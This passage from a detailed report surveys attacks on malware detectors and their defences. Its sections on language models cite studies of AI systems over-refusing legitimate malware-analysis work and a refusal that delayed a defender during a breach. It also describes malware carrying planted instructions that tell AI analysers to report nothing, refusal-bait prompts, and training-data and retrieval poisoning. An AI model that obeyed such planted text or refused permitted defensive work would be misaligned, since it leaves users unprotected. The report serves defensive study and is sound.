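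These records don't show what the uploader wanted. The uploader might have been trying to poison training data, but a malware author checking which variants the engines missed, or a student trying out the rewriting tool, would have left the same traces on VirusTotal.

The records also don't show that any detector became worse. Showing harm would require training the same detector with and without the mutated files and comparing the results. It isn't obvious which way the results would differ. Suppose the files have the toy malware's two features, suspicious system calls and packed content. Each file labelled malicious pushes the weights of those features up, with a force of about 0.12, so the detector becomes slightly more certain that such files are malicious. That wouldn't help the ransomware's author, but it could hurt the developer of the office administration tool, which makes the same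 system calls. A model that sorts malware into families might be harmed more, because one family would be overrepresented in its training data and some of that family's files can't run.

The case does show that vendors label files without checking whether the files do anything. AndroVenom relied on the same practice to get 160 harmless apps flagged.

### Who planted the false positives of 2012?

The habit was an open secret in the industry long before that. In 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab demonstrated that some vendors copied each other's verdicts. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), citing Reuters, describes how a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. Kaspersky Lab (2015) gives the number of files as 20, and the two accounts would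 agree if only half of those had received a false verdict. Kaspersky publicized the experiment and gave the samples to journalists.

Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. His company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all the products did, although Dr.Web had never called the files malicious.

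In August 2015, Reuters accused Kaspersky of going much further. Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, quoted two anonymous former employees who claimed that the company had secretly tried for years to make competitors flag harmless files, and that its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks to punish rivals for copying. They said engineers would add malicious code to a common piece of software and send it to VirusTotal anonymously. Competitors would flag the doctored copy, and if it was similar enough to the original, their products might flag the original too. The sources named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and, according to Dark Reading's *Reuters* (2015), said the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013.

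Kaspersky Lab denied everything except the public experiment of 2010. When Reuters followed up two weeks later with a story based on emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) questioned whether the emails were genuine and repeated its denial.

But someone has carried out attacks of this kind. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) describes one whose victims included his own company. For several months in 2012, the company's laboratory kept receiving slightly altered copies of three legitimate programs, including a game shop's software, through VirusTotal and similar channels. Each copy contained a piece of malicious code, placed where automatic systems would look for it. The company's systems stored several dozen of these files as malware. In November, the programs' owners released new versions, which the company's products flagged as malicious.

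The delay makes sense if the products compared new files with known malware but exempted known clean files. Suppose they flagged any other file at least 90% identical to one in the malware database. The original program would match its doctored copy, but the products wouldn't flag it because it was on the list of clean files. They would flag a new version that was 95% identical to the copy, because it wasn't on the list yet.

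The attacks continued in 2013. Vendors met privately in Berlin that October to share information but did not identify a culprit. Some attendees suspected another antivirus company, while others suspected a powerful malware author who was studying how the products worked. Eugene Kaspersky has an obvious interest in presenting his firm as a victim, but ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that AVG and Microsoft had also noticed a campaign to create false positives, and that neither had blamed anyone.

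The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. There is good evidence that some vendors copied verdicts, because two companies tested this and one shared its samples. Several affected companies reported the campaign of 2012 and 2013. Two anonymous sources and some disputed emails implicate Kaspersky, which flatly denied the accusation, and this is too little evidence to settle whether it was responsible.

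The campaign shows that real attackers could get false labels into vendors' collections, which is the step before a model is trained on them. It resembles the laboratory attack on TikTok, in which a few mislabelled copies of the app made detectors flag the genuine one. But Kaspersky describes a comparison with a database of stored files, and nobody has shown that the doctored programs changed what a machine-learning model had learned.

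### Fake reports sent to Microsoft

Microsoft has made the most direct claim that criminals attack training data. Its researchers gave a talk about Microsoft's antivirus product, Windows Defender, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. According to the abstract in InfoconDB's *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), they had seen attackers send fake telemetry (the reports that customers' computers send to Microsoft about the files they encounter). The attackers were trying to poison the training data so that Microsoft's models would classify certain malware as harmless.

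Parikh's (2018) slides, *Protecting the Protector*, describe attackers who generated artificial traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a signing certificate. Microsoft first noticed a large amount of traffic that its systems couldn't classify. Class Central's listing of the talk's contents dates attacks on certificate reputation to early 2017.

The counting example for backdoors shows how an attacker could benefit from this. If Microsoft had five malicious and five benign reports about files signed with a certificate, and the attacker added 990 fake benign reports, the certificate's weight would fall from 0 to $\ln(5/995) \approx -5.3$. Signing malware that scores 2 would then lower its score to −3.3. The certificate would work like a trigger that, unlike most triggers, only its owner could use.

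This is an outsider's reconstruction. The slides concern the certificate's reputation, and Microsoft might have kept reputations separate from the data used to train its models. The abstract mentions only attempts, and neither it nor the slides report that any malware got through as a result. Microsoft also had a product to promote. But it could see the reports as they arrived, and fake reports in favour of one certificate are hard to explain as an accident or as coursework. The attackers' intent is therefore clearer here than in the VirusTotal case.

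Attackers also test their malware against antivirus products. Microsoft describes underground services that help criminals get malware past these products. It argues that keeping detectors in the cloud undermines this testing, because attackers then have to do it where Microsoft can watch them. Such services are probably a bigger practical problem than poisoning, because their customers need only a version of the malware that gets past current detectors, not access to anyone's training data.

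### The cases by strength of evidence

The ranking below depends on whether a second party confirmed the event, whether anybody published measurements, and whether the evidence supports the particular claim in the row. The Kaspersky affair takes up three rows because it involves separate claims with different evidence. A low-ranked claim is poorly documented but may still be true.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Support | Still unknown | Strength |
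|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a game got malware past Cylance, 2019 | Product test | Published method, vendor's confirmation, CERT's warning | True success rate (50% to 89%), and why the network learned the preference | Strong |
| Antivirus vendors copied each other's false verdicts, 2010 | Product test | Public experiment by Kaspersky, similar test by Dr.Web | Whether vendors still do it as much | Fairly strong |
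| Altered malware lowers the number of VirusTotal engines that flag it, 2026 | Product test | Measurements by two teams, one with a control | What the engines had learned, and how complete products would respond | Moderate |
| A copied model helped emails past Proofpoint's filter, 2019 | Product test | Official vulnerability record, vendor's advisories | Success rate | Moderate |
| Somebody planted doctored software to cause false positives, 2012–2013 | Real attack | Reports from several affected vendors | Who did it, and whether any trained model changed | Moderate |
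| Attackers sent Microsoft fake reports to poison its training data, by 2018 | Real attack | The victim's own account | Whether it worked, and on what scale | Moderate to weak |
| Mutated ransomware poisoned detectors through VirusTotal, 2020 | Real uploads, disputed purpose | One team's report of the uploads | Intent, and harm to any detector | Weak |
| Kaspersky ran the campaign against its rivals | Allegation | Two anonymous sources and disputed emails | Nearly everything, since the company denies it | Weak |

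## Are language models that analyse malware open to the same attacks?

Security companies now also use language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, to read suspicious files. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained to follow instructions. An analyst can ask it what a program does without first training it on labelled malware. Attackers have responded by putting text aimed at these models in their malware, though no public report names a security product that such text has defeated.

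### How a language model triages code

Triage means sorting files by how urgently they need attention. Software first turns the file into text the model can read. In the pipelines that Fetterman (2026) describes for Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, the model receives readable text extracted from the file. Some tools also give it decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the source code. The model then returns a verdict or answers an analyst's question about part of the program. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which the model works through a program step by step with the analyst's tools, sometimes with permission to run commands.

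A trained detector computes its verdict from a fixed list of features. A language model draws its verdict $v$ from a probability distribution:

$$v \sim p_\theta\big(v \mid q,\, t(z)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the analyst's question, $t(z)$ is the text extracted from the file $z$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The same file can get different verdicts on different runs. The model usually answers with a word rather than a score, so a vendor can't simply raise a cut-off until false alarms become rare.

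The larger difference is that a sentence added to $t(z)$ can change how a language model interprets the rest of its input, including the question. In the toy detector, familiar text only lowers a file's score by 1.5.

Language models are too slow to replace detectors. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a group of AI agents spent 46 minutes on one modest, undefended sample. At that speed, 1,000 files a day would occupy 32 such groups around the clock, and a feed of a million files would be impractical. A vendor would more plausibly use language models on the files that faster tools can't classify.

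Language models also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* presents a benchmark in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the hidden entry points that testers had planted in compiled programs, and most models often flagged clean programs. Newer models may do better. Compiled programs are hard for these models partly because steps that run one after another can lie far apart in the file. Analysts may not catch the models' errors. Help Net Security cites a study in which security professionals using generative AI did no better than beginners without it and struggled to spot the tool's mistakes.

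### Text that poses as an instruction

Training doesn't give language models a reliable way to tell instructions from the data they examine. An attacker can therefore put instructions in the data for the model to follow, which is called prompt injection. When the data is a malicious file, this is a form of evasion attack. Unlike the game text that got malware past Cylance's detector, the instructions don't have to be text the model has learned to associate with harmless files, as long as the model follows them.

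In June 2025, Check Point Research documented the first known case of malware containing instructions meant to mislead AI models. Somebody in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded the unfinished malware to VirusTotal. The instructions were for any AI model to abandon its task and report that it had found nothing. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instructions.

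By October 2026, Talos had collected 84 malware samples containing text of this kind, from four families and dating from January 2025 to July 2026. In the earliest family, the text falsely describes the program as harmless. Fetterman found identical text in nine other scripts by at least four unrelated authors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor in authorised attack testing. Copying the text takes no skill, so its spread is weak evidence of whether it works.

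The most effective techniques Talos tested steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the success rates of evasion attacks on detectors, because steering the result covers more than getting a benign verdict. Fetterman adds that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can search for it without a language model.

The collection also doesn't show how common the technique is. Talos looks for samples by searching file metadata for traces of AI use, so it finds only samples that match its search terms. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks, reports that only 12 of 405 malware samples with any connection to AI had appeared on computers protected by the company's product. Most of the rest were prototypes, security tests and researchers' submissions. The 405 include malware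 that merely borrows an AI brand's name, so the proportion may be different for Talos's 84 samples.

Some of the text comes from capable attackers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware that it attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains fake error messages that imitate those of the analysis software, apparently to convince an AI agent that its session has failed and that it should stop. No static engine on VirusTotal flagged the file in late June, but the engines may never have passed the messages to a language model, and SentinelLABS reports no test on one, so this result doesn't show that the messages worked.

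### Text meant to provoke a refusal

Developers also train language models to refuse requests on certain subjects, such as help with weapons. An attacker can exploit this by putting such a request in the file. The model may then refuse to continue before it has examined the malicious code.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script containing such a request. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used the script to download further malware in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The request has no effect when the script runs, so ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. Criminals who plant malicious code in public software libraries have tried something similar. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, found a sample designed to trigger refusals in the AI scanners that check these libraries.

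No product is publicly known to have failed because of the UAC-0099 script. ESET names none, and neither does Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), which quotes ESET's head of AI at length. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) says that public reports identify no model or product that the technique got past. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the technique fails. A scanner that stopped analysing a file might leave no trace that anyone would investigate, and a vendor would have little reason to announce the failure.

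Models do refuse security work, even without planted text. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made while defending computers in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of all the requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%.

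The cause seems to be that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones and take little account of what the person intends. Campbell and colleagues reach this conclusion by comparing two classifiers that predicted refusals. One used only a numerical summary of each request's meaning and predicted fairly well, with an AUC of 0.827. The other used only whether the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission, and its AUC of 0.572 was little better than guessing. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages may no longer hold.

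A more recent refusal did delay a real defender's response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. During a breach in July 2026, the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data. Talos doesn't attribute the refusal to planted text, but the case shows that a refusal can hinder a defender during an attack, which is apparently what UAC-0099 was hoping for.

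Whether a refusal helps the malware depends on the software around the model. A refusal lets the file through if the software blocks only files that the model labels malicious, but the file stays blocked if the software releases only those labelled benign. The security company Zscaler recommends escalating a file whenever a scanner refuses to judge it, but frequent refusals would add to analysts' work. At the 34.3% rate that Campbell and colleagues found, human analysts would receive 343 of every 1,000 files, though models may refuse files more or less often than students' questions.

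### Cloudflare's experiment

The most detailed public measurements come from Cloudflare's *Threat report* (April 2026). Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and checks them for abuse. In March, its researchers found a script for disguising internet traffic that contained a lot of text assuring AI reviewers that the script was harmless. They added similar text to 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked, then asked seven commercially available language models to judge them, in 18,400 calls. This was a laboratory test and did not evaluate a finished security product.

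None of the three flagship models detected fewer scripts when a moderate amount of text was added. One detected 67% with or without it, and the others rose from 61% to 64% and from 62% to 67%. The four cheaper models varied more. One fell from 90% to 67%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, and another fell from 72% to 67%. The other two rose from 65% to 75% and from 59% to 65%, perhaps because they treated the assurances as a sign of fraud.

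The size of the script mattered far more. The table averages over the models.

| Script size | Scripts | Caught without added text | Caught with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The average, weighted by the number of scripts in each row, is 66.8% without the text and 66.9% with it. Cloudflare emphasises a larger effect, a fall from 67.3% to 53.3% in a group of tests that it selected by the ratio of added text to code. Most of that fall is probably due to file size. The same text makes up less of a large file, so large scripts are bound to be overrepresented in that group, and the models missed most large scripts anyway.

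Models fail on large scripts partly because of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The windows in the test held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so the researchers had to cut any script over 3 MB and may have removed the malicious part. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code within the window when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. This is a limit on how much the models can read carefully and is unrelated to instructions or refusals.

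Attackers seem to be trying to defeat AI security tools with added text. ESET mentions a malicious package padded with repeated text, apparently to exhaust a language model's context window. IT Brew reports that some phishing emails now contain hidden passages of harmless text, apparently to make AI filters classify the whole message as harmless. The researchers who found these emails saw a few dozen distinct cases in one week but said they had not seen the trick work.

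All 100 scripts in Cloudflare's test were malicious or abusive, so it couldn't measure false positives, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. More than a third were proxies or similar tools, which break Cloudflare's rules but could reasonably be classified as harmless. The number of calls also doesn't quite match the number of models. Seven models judging 23 versions of 100 scripts would make 16,100 calls, and eight models would make 18,400.

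With the largest amount of added text, one model's detection rate differed by 14 percentage points depending on the language of the text. This side result suggests another shortcut, because the text's language has no bearing on what a script does.

### Can attackers poison the language model itself?

All of these attacks happen at run time, after training. Attackers could also poison the training data, because developers train language models largely on public web pages, which anybody can write.

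In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents this takes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on text that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

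The counting example for backdoors suggests why an attacker needn't control a fixed percentage of the training data, as many people had assumed they must. The trigger's weight in that example was $\ln(5/95)$, which depends only on the files carrying the trigger. If the training set grew from 10,000 files to ten million and still contained only ten genuine carriers, the same 90 planted files would give the same weight. Similarly, a phrase that almost nobody else uses stays rare however much text a developer collects. Language models don't learn by such simple counting, but the result is consistent with the example.

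Producing gibberish, as the models did in this experiment, is much simpler than examining programs correctly and calling a malicious one harmless only when it carries a trigger. The largest model was also small by commercial standards, and developers filter their data and train models further before release. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that teaches a model particular tasks. That result is more relevant to a security company that fine-tunes a model on its own malware reports. But no published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a general-purpose language model that makes it call malware harmless.

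A run-time attack could still poison a detector if the vendor used a language model's verdicts as training labels. For malware that scores 2 in the toy detector, wrong labels outweigh correct ones once more than 12% of the labels are wrong. If added text led the model to label 35% of such files benign, and the vendor had no other source of labels, the next detector would learn to score them lower. Votes from ordinary antivirus engines would prevent most of this, because they don't follow instructions in a file.

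### Fake threat reports

Attackers could also fake the written threat reports that analysts read and that software extracts facts from. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on genuine reports and used it to write false ones. Professional threat hunters accepted the fake reports about as often as the genuine ones.

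The researchers then fed the fake reports to a system that builds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which malware exploits which flaw. The system added false links to the graph, which then gave wrong answers to queries. A defender who relied on it might look for the wrong malware or fix the wrong flaw. This was a laboratory demonstration using fake text from a model that is now very outdated, and convincing reports are much easier to write today.

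In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) studied software that collects such text by picking out security news from social networks, forums and blogs. They used language models to write fake posts that the software's classifiers accepted as relevant. This evasion attack makes two others possible: flooding analysts with false alarms, and poisoning any model that later trains on the collected posts.

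Many companies now connect a language model to a store of documents. When somebody asks a question, the software adds the most relevant documents to the model's input. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues showed that an attacker can control the answer to a chosen question about 90% of the time by adding five texts to a store of millions. If the software retrieves five documents per question, five fakes written to match the question can fill all five places, much as the copies of TikTok filled each other's neighbourhoods and got past the label filter.

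Their experiments used general-knowledge questions, so they don't show how easily a store of threat reports could be corrupted. Such a store might be easier to corrupt when a campaign is new, because there are few genuine reports to compete with the fakes. But a company can restrict the store to publishers it trusts, which is hardly possible for a feed of malware samples. An attack on the store also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the fake reports undoes it, whereas a backdoor in the weights would remain.

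## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can undo an attack on a document store by deleting the fake reports, but by the time anyone finds the bad files in a detector's training data, the detector has already learned from them. Vendors can act before training, during it, afterwards, or once the detector is running on customers' computers. No single measure covers both evasion and poisoning. Detectors with non-negative weights and detectors that vote over parts of a file have mathematical proofs of robustness, but each proof covers only certain changes to a file. For the other defences, a good test result means little unless the attacker in the test knew about the defence. Researchers have tested both filters and hardened detectors against attacks that adapt to them, but have tested PBP, a method for removing backdoors, only against attacks that predate it.

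### Records, caps and second opinions

A provenance record lists who submitted each training file, when, and where its label came from. It doesn't stop an attack, but once one of a submitter's files looks suspicious, the vendor can find the rest, delete them and retrain. In the counting example for backdoors, 90 planted files gave the trigger a weight of −2.9, and deleting them and retraining returns the weight to 0.

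Vendors can also limit how many files they accept from one source. With a cap of ten files per submitter, 15 of the 20 files carrying the trigger are benign, so the trigger's weight is $\ln(5/15) \approx -1.1$. Malware that scored 2 without the trigger scores 0.9 with it, and the detector still flags it. The attacker can get round the cap by opening nine accounts, which costs almost nothing on a service that accepts uploads from anyone. A cap works best where accounts are expensive, for example among paying customers. It does little against very small attacks, such as five copies of TikTok, and it discards much of what large honest contributors send. These figures come from the toy example, because malware researchers have mostly measured filters rather than caps.

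Independent relabelling means checking a label with a method that doesn't share the first method's mistakes. It should work well against label spoofing, because running a spoofed app in a sandbox would show that the known malicious file inside it never executes. If each run takes two minutes, a million new files a month would occupy about 46 sandboxes around the clock, which seems affordable for a security company. But Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that malware can check whether it is in a virtual machine and hide its behaviour there. A run that shows no malicious behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a file is harmless.

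Relabelling a random sample takes less work than relabelling the whole training set, and it catches attacks that falsify many labels. If 1% of labels are false, a sample of 500 files will contain about five of them. But if an attacker mislabels only five copies of one app, a sample of 1% of the training set has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Relabelling doesn't help against a clean-label backdoor, because the labels are already correct.

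### Filters and the variety of harmless software

A filter for anomalous samples needs a definition of normal, which is hard to find for harmless software. An in-house tool, a hobby project or the output of a rare compiler may resemble nothing else in the training set. Suppose 2% of a million benign files are oddities like these, and an attacker plants 30 files. A filter that discards the strangest 2% removes about 20,000 genuine files to catch 30 planted ones at best. Without those genuine files, the detector raises more false alarms on programs like the office administration tool. (Deep k-NN, which filters by label, left two detectors missing more than 85% of malware.)

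An attacker who expects a filter can also make the planted files look ordinary. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured how much this helps. They trained boosted decision trees on samples from two editions of EMBER, with a trigger planted in 1% of the training files. They used the same trigger features throughout and varied only their values. The filter was an isolation forest set to treat 2% of files as anomalous. The table gives averages over three runs in which the attacker planted benign files that resembled malware.

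| Trigger values | Attack success, EMBER 2018 | Planted files found | Attack success, EMBER2024 | Planted files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Chosen to match existing benign files | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Low influence on the verdict, and found together in benign files | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

The filter found every planted file with rare values but almost none of those that imitated ordinary software. The difference was smaller for a filter based on clustering, which found 64% to 77% of the planted files with conspicuous triggers and 27% to 44% of those with less conspicuous ones.

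These success rates are for detectors trained on all the planted files, so they don't show how much a backdoor weakens when a filter removes a tenth of those files. Some also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 17 to 19 percentage points. Utomo and colleagues changed only lists of features and built no working programs. Even so, the results extend the evidence for clean-label backdoors to files from 2023 and 2024. The choice of planted files mattered even more on this newer data. With randomly chosen benign files, the rare-value trigger succeeded in 15.7% of cases instead of 99.1%.

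### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each malicious file's ordinary loss with the loss on the worst version an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}_i} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(\varphi(T(z_i))),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the set of allowed changes to file $z_i$. For benign files it contains only "no change", since their authors aren't trying to evade detection.

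In the toy detector, the worst-case version of the malware includes familiar text and publisher details and scores −0.5. Its loss is 0.97, compared with 0.13 for the original. Training on it with the correct label pushes on the weights with a force of 0.62, about five times the force from the original. This raises all four weights, including the two negative ones. The altered malware becomes easier to catch, but every benign program with familiar text or publisher details also moves closer to being flagged.

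Nobody can search every allowed change to a real program, so the defender trains the detector on the worst version that an attack tool finds. The detector learns to resist that tool. McFadden and colleagues tested their hardened detectors against a new attack policy trained on them, and the protection largely disappeared when the attacker had code that the defender lacked. Rullo notes that other evaluations used the same attack strategies for training and testing. Rullo also cites work by Zainab and colleagues in which hardening helped in some cases but didn't consistently protect against different attacks.

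Gimenez and colleagues report one of the best results, with little apparent loss in detection performance. They ran eight attacks from one toolkit on 200 malicious Windows programs that the detector had recognised, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. Boosted trees using EMBER's features withstood all eight attacks for 75% of the programs. Adversarial training, with access to 1,033 altered examples, raised this to about 95%. The AUC barely changed, at 97.6% compared with 97.5%.

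However, the altered training files apparently came from the same toolkit as the test attacks. The AUC also averages over every possible cut-off, so a detector can keep a high AUC while missing more malware at the 0.1% false positive rate a vendor needs. The defence also takes extra computation, as it did for Li and colleagues, because someone has to generate the altered files and should run each one to check that it still works.

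### Removing the reward for looking harmless

Attackers can lower a file's score by adding signs of harmlessness, because a detector subtracts points for them. If the toy detector's two negative weights are set to zero, nothing the attacker adds can lower the score, and the malware with familiar text and publisher details scores 2 again.

The defence also causes a false alarm on a benign installer that has all four features. The installer used to score −0.5 and pass, but now it scores 2, the same as the malware, so the detector flags it. Raising the cut-off to 2 would let both programs pass, because they differ only in features that the detector no longer counts.

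A monotone detector's score can't fall when its inputs rise. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this idea to MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. It found that only 0.6% of altered files evaded the constrained network, though in theory none should have. Earlier researchers had reported a 100% evasion rate for the original. *Mal2GCN* (2021) enforces the constraint by setting negative weights to zero after each pass through the training data. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, began with a fully constrained network and then relaxed the constraint to recover accuracy.

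The proof also requires that an attacker can't lower the value of any feature, but some of EMBER's features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding other material. If a detector measured suspicious calls as a share of all the functions a program declares, 5 out of 20 would be 25%. Declaring 80 more harmless functions would reduce the share to 5%, which would lower the score even though the feature's weight is positive.

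Gimenez and colleagues tested monotone boosted trees on EMBER's features without meeting this requirement. The constraint lowered the AUC from 97.5% to 92.7% and added no protection. The monotone trees withstood the attacks for 73.5% of programs, compared with 75% for ordinary trees.

The same team then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower. With these, no attack got past the monotone trees, but their AUC was only 76.2%. Ordinary trees using the same features had an AUC of 92.3%, and the attacks failed for 99% of programs. In this test, the choice of features provided nearly all the protection.

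Attackers can also replace a system call with an equivalent one, which lowers the first call's count and raises the second's. If the counts change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, their sum is still 4, so a detector can safely use the sum. ERDALT, a method from the same paper, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood 96% of the attacks with an AUC of 93.0%, but the proof covers only the kinds of change in the examples it learned from.

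### A cheaper guarantee for Android

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced the cost of monotone detectors with an Android detector called MalSets. It treats an app's Drebin features as a set of text entries. A network turns each entry into 200 numbers, none of them negative. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number from any entry in the app, then adds up these maxima using non-negative weights. An added entry can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so for any original set of entries $S$ and any additions $o$,

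$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

Keeping the maximum also stops weak signs of malice from adding up in large, harmless apps. A harmless app with 600 entries worth 0.01 each has a sum of 6, while malware with three entries worth 1 each has a sum of only 3. Their maxima are 0.01 and 1, so the malware correctly scores higher. Using sums instead of maxima in MalSets lowered its $F_1$ score by only 2.1 points. Much of MalSets's advantage over a fully constrained network probably comes from letting the network that reads each entry use negative weights.

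The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker in the table knew everything about the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app. For MalSets, the researchers adapted the attack to the detector's structure. In the last column, the attacker altered all the malware, and analysts labelled the altered apps chosen for each update.

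| Detector | $F_1$ without attack | Malware that evaded detection | $F_1$ under attack with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 |
| Neural network, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% | 13.1 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

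The constraint lowers MalSets's $F_1$ score by 9.7 points when nobody attacks. When the attacker alters all the malware, the constraint raises it by only 1.7 points, as long as analysts keep labelling altered apps correctly. The improvement is 8.1 points if the attacker lowers the apps' scores enough that analysts don't see them. Whether the constraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the malware attackers alter. All these $F_1$ scores are low, so a detector can be impossible to evade by adding code and still miss a lot of unaltered malware or raise many false alarms.

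Herzog and colleagues also examined the toy installer problem, in which a benign program has every malicious feature the detector can read. This affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 entries, but only 3% when it could read every entry.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, as Scano and colleagues' attack can. It doesn't prevent poisoning either. An attacker could add malicious-looking features to harmless apps and submit the apps for training, which would teach the detector to give those features less weight.

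### Certifying a verdict by vote

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can reverse a particular verdict. One method divides the file into parts, classifies each part separately and takes a majority vote. If a change can affect at most $k$ parts, a malicious verdict is safe when

$$n_{\text{mal}} - k > n_{\text{ben}} + k$$

where $n_{\text{mal}}$ and $n_{\text{ben}}$ are the votes for each verdict before the change.

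Suppose a detector splits a 1,000 KB file into 20 parts of 50 KB, classifies 15 as malicious and 5 as benign, and decides by majority vote. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of up to 150 KB can alter at most four parts. Even if all four votes switch to benign, the result is still 11 to 9 for malicious. The proof holds regardless of what the attacker writes there or how much the attacker knows about the detector.

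*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), by Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues, uses a vote over chunks of a file to certify verdicts against overwritten and inserted content. "De-randomised" means that the division into chunks is fixed, so counting the votes gives an exact answer. The researchers tested the method on three networks that read raw bytes, including MalConv, and reported that it was more robust against many attacks.

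Randomised methods instead vote over altered copies of the whole input. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of a file to certify against a limited number of edits. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) divides EMBER's features into groups of about 50 features. For each file, it makes 50 copies of these features, sets a random 20% of the groups to zero in each copy, adds noise to some of the remaining features and takes a majority vote.

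The 50 copies that vote are only a sample of all the possible copies, so the certificate has to allow for chance. Giri and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that probably contains the true share of malicious votes. If 45 of the 50 copies vote malicious, the true share is at least about 79% at 95% confidence. If only 30 do, it could be as low as 46%, so there might not be a malicious majority among all the possible copies.

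Such a guarantee is stronger when each vote is based on less of the file. If each copy keeps only 10% of the groups, changing one group can affect at most 10% of the votes, and a 79% majority survives the change of any two groups. If each copy keeps 80%, changing a single group can affect up to 80% of the votes, so deletion alone guarantees nothing and the certificate holds only if the changes are small. But a detector given only a tenth of a file has much less evidence for its verdict. Gimenez and colleagues note that an earlier smoothing method for Windows malware significantly lowered the detector's accuracy. Making and classifying 50 copies of each file also takes far more computation than classifying it once.

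The limit on size is a more serious problem for malware than for images. A heavily altered photograph looks wrong to the person the attacker wants to fool, but a victim of malware doesn't look at the program's contents. In the example with 20 parts, the attacker can add 11 benign votes by appending 550 KB of harmless material, and the detector then classifies the file as benign by 16 votes to 15. If malware occupies only a small part of a large program, the benign parts may outvote it before the attacker adds anything.

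### Removing a backdoor after training

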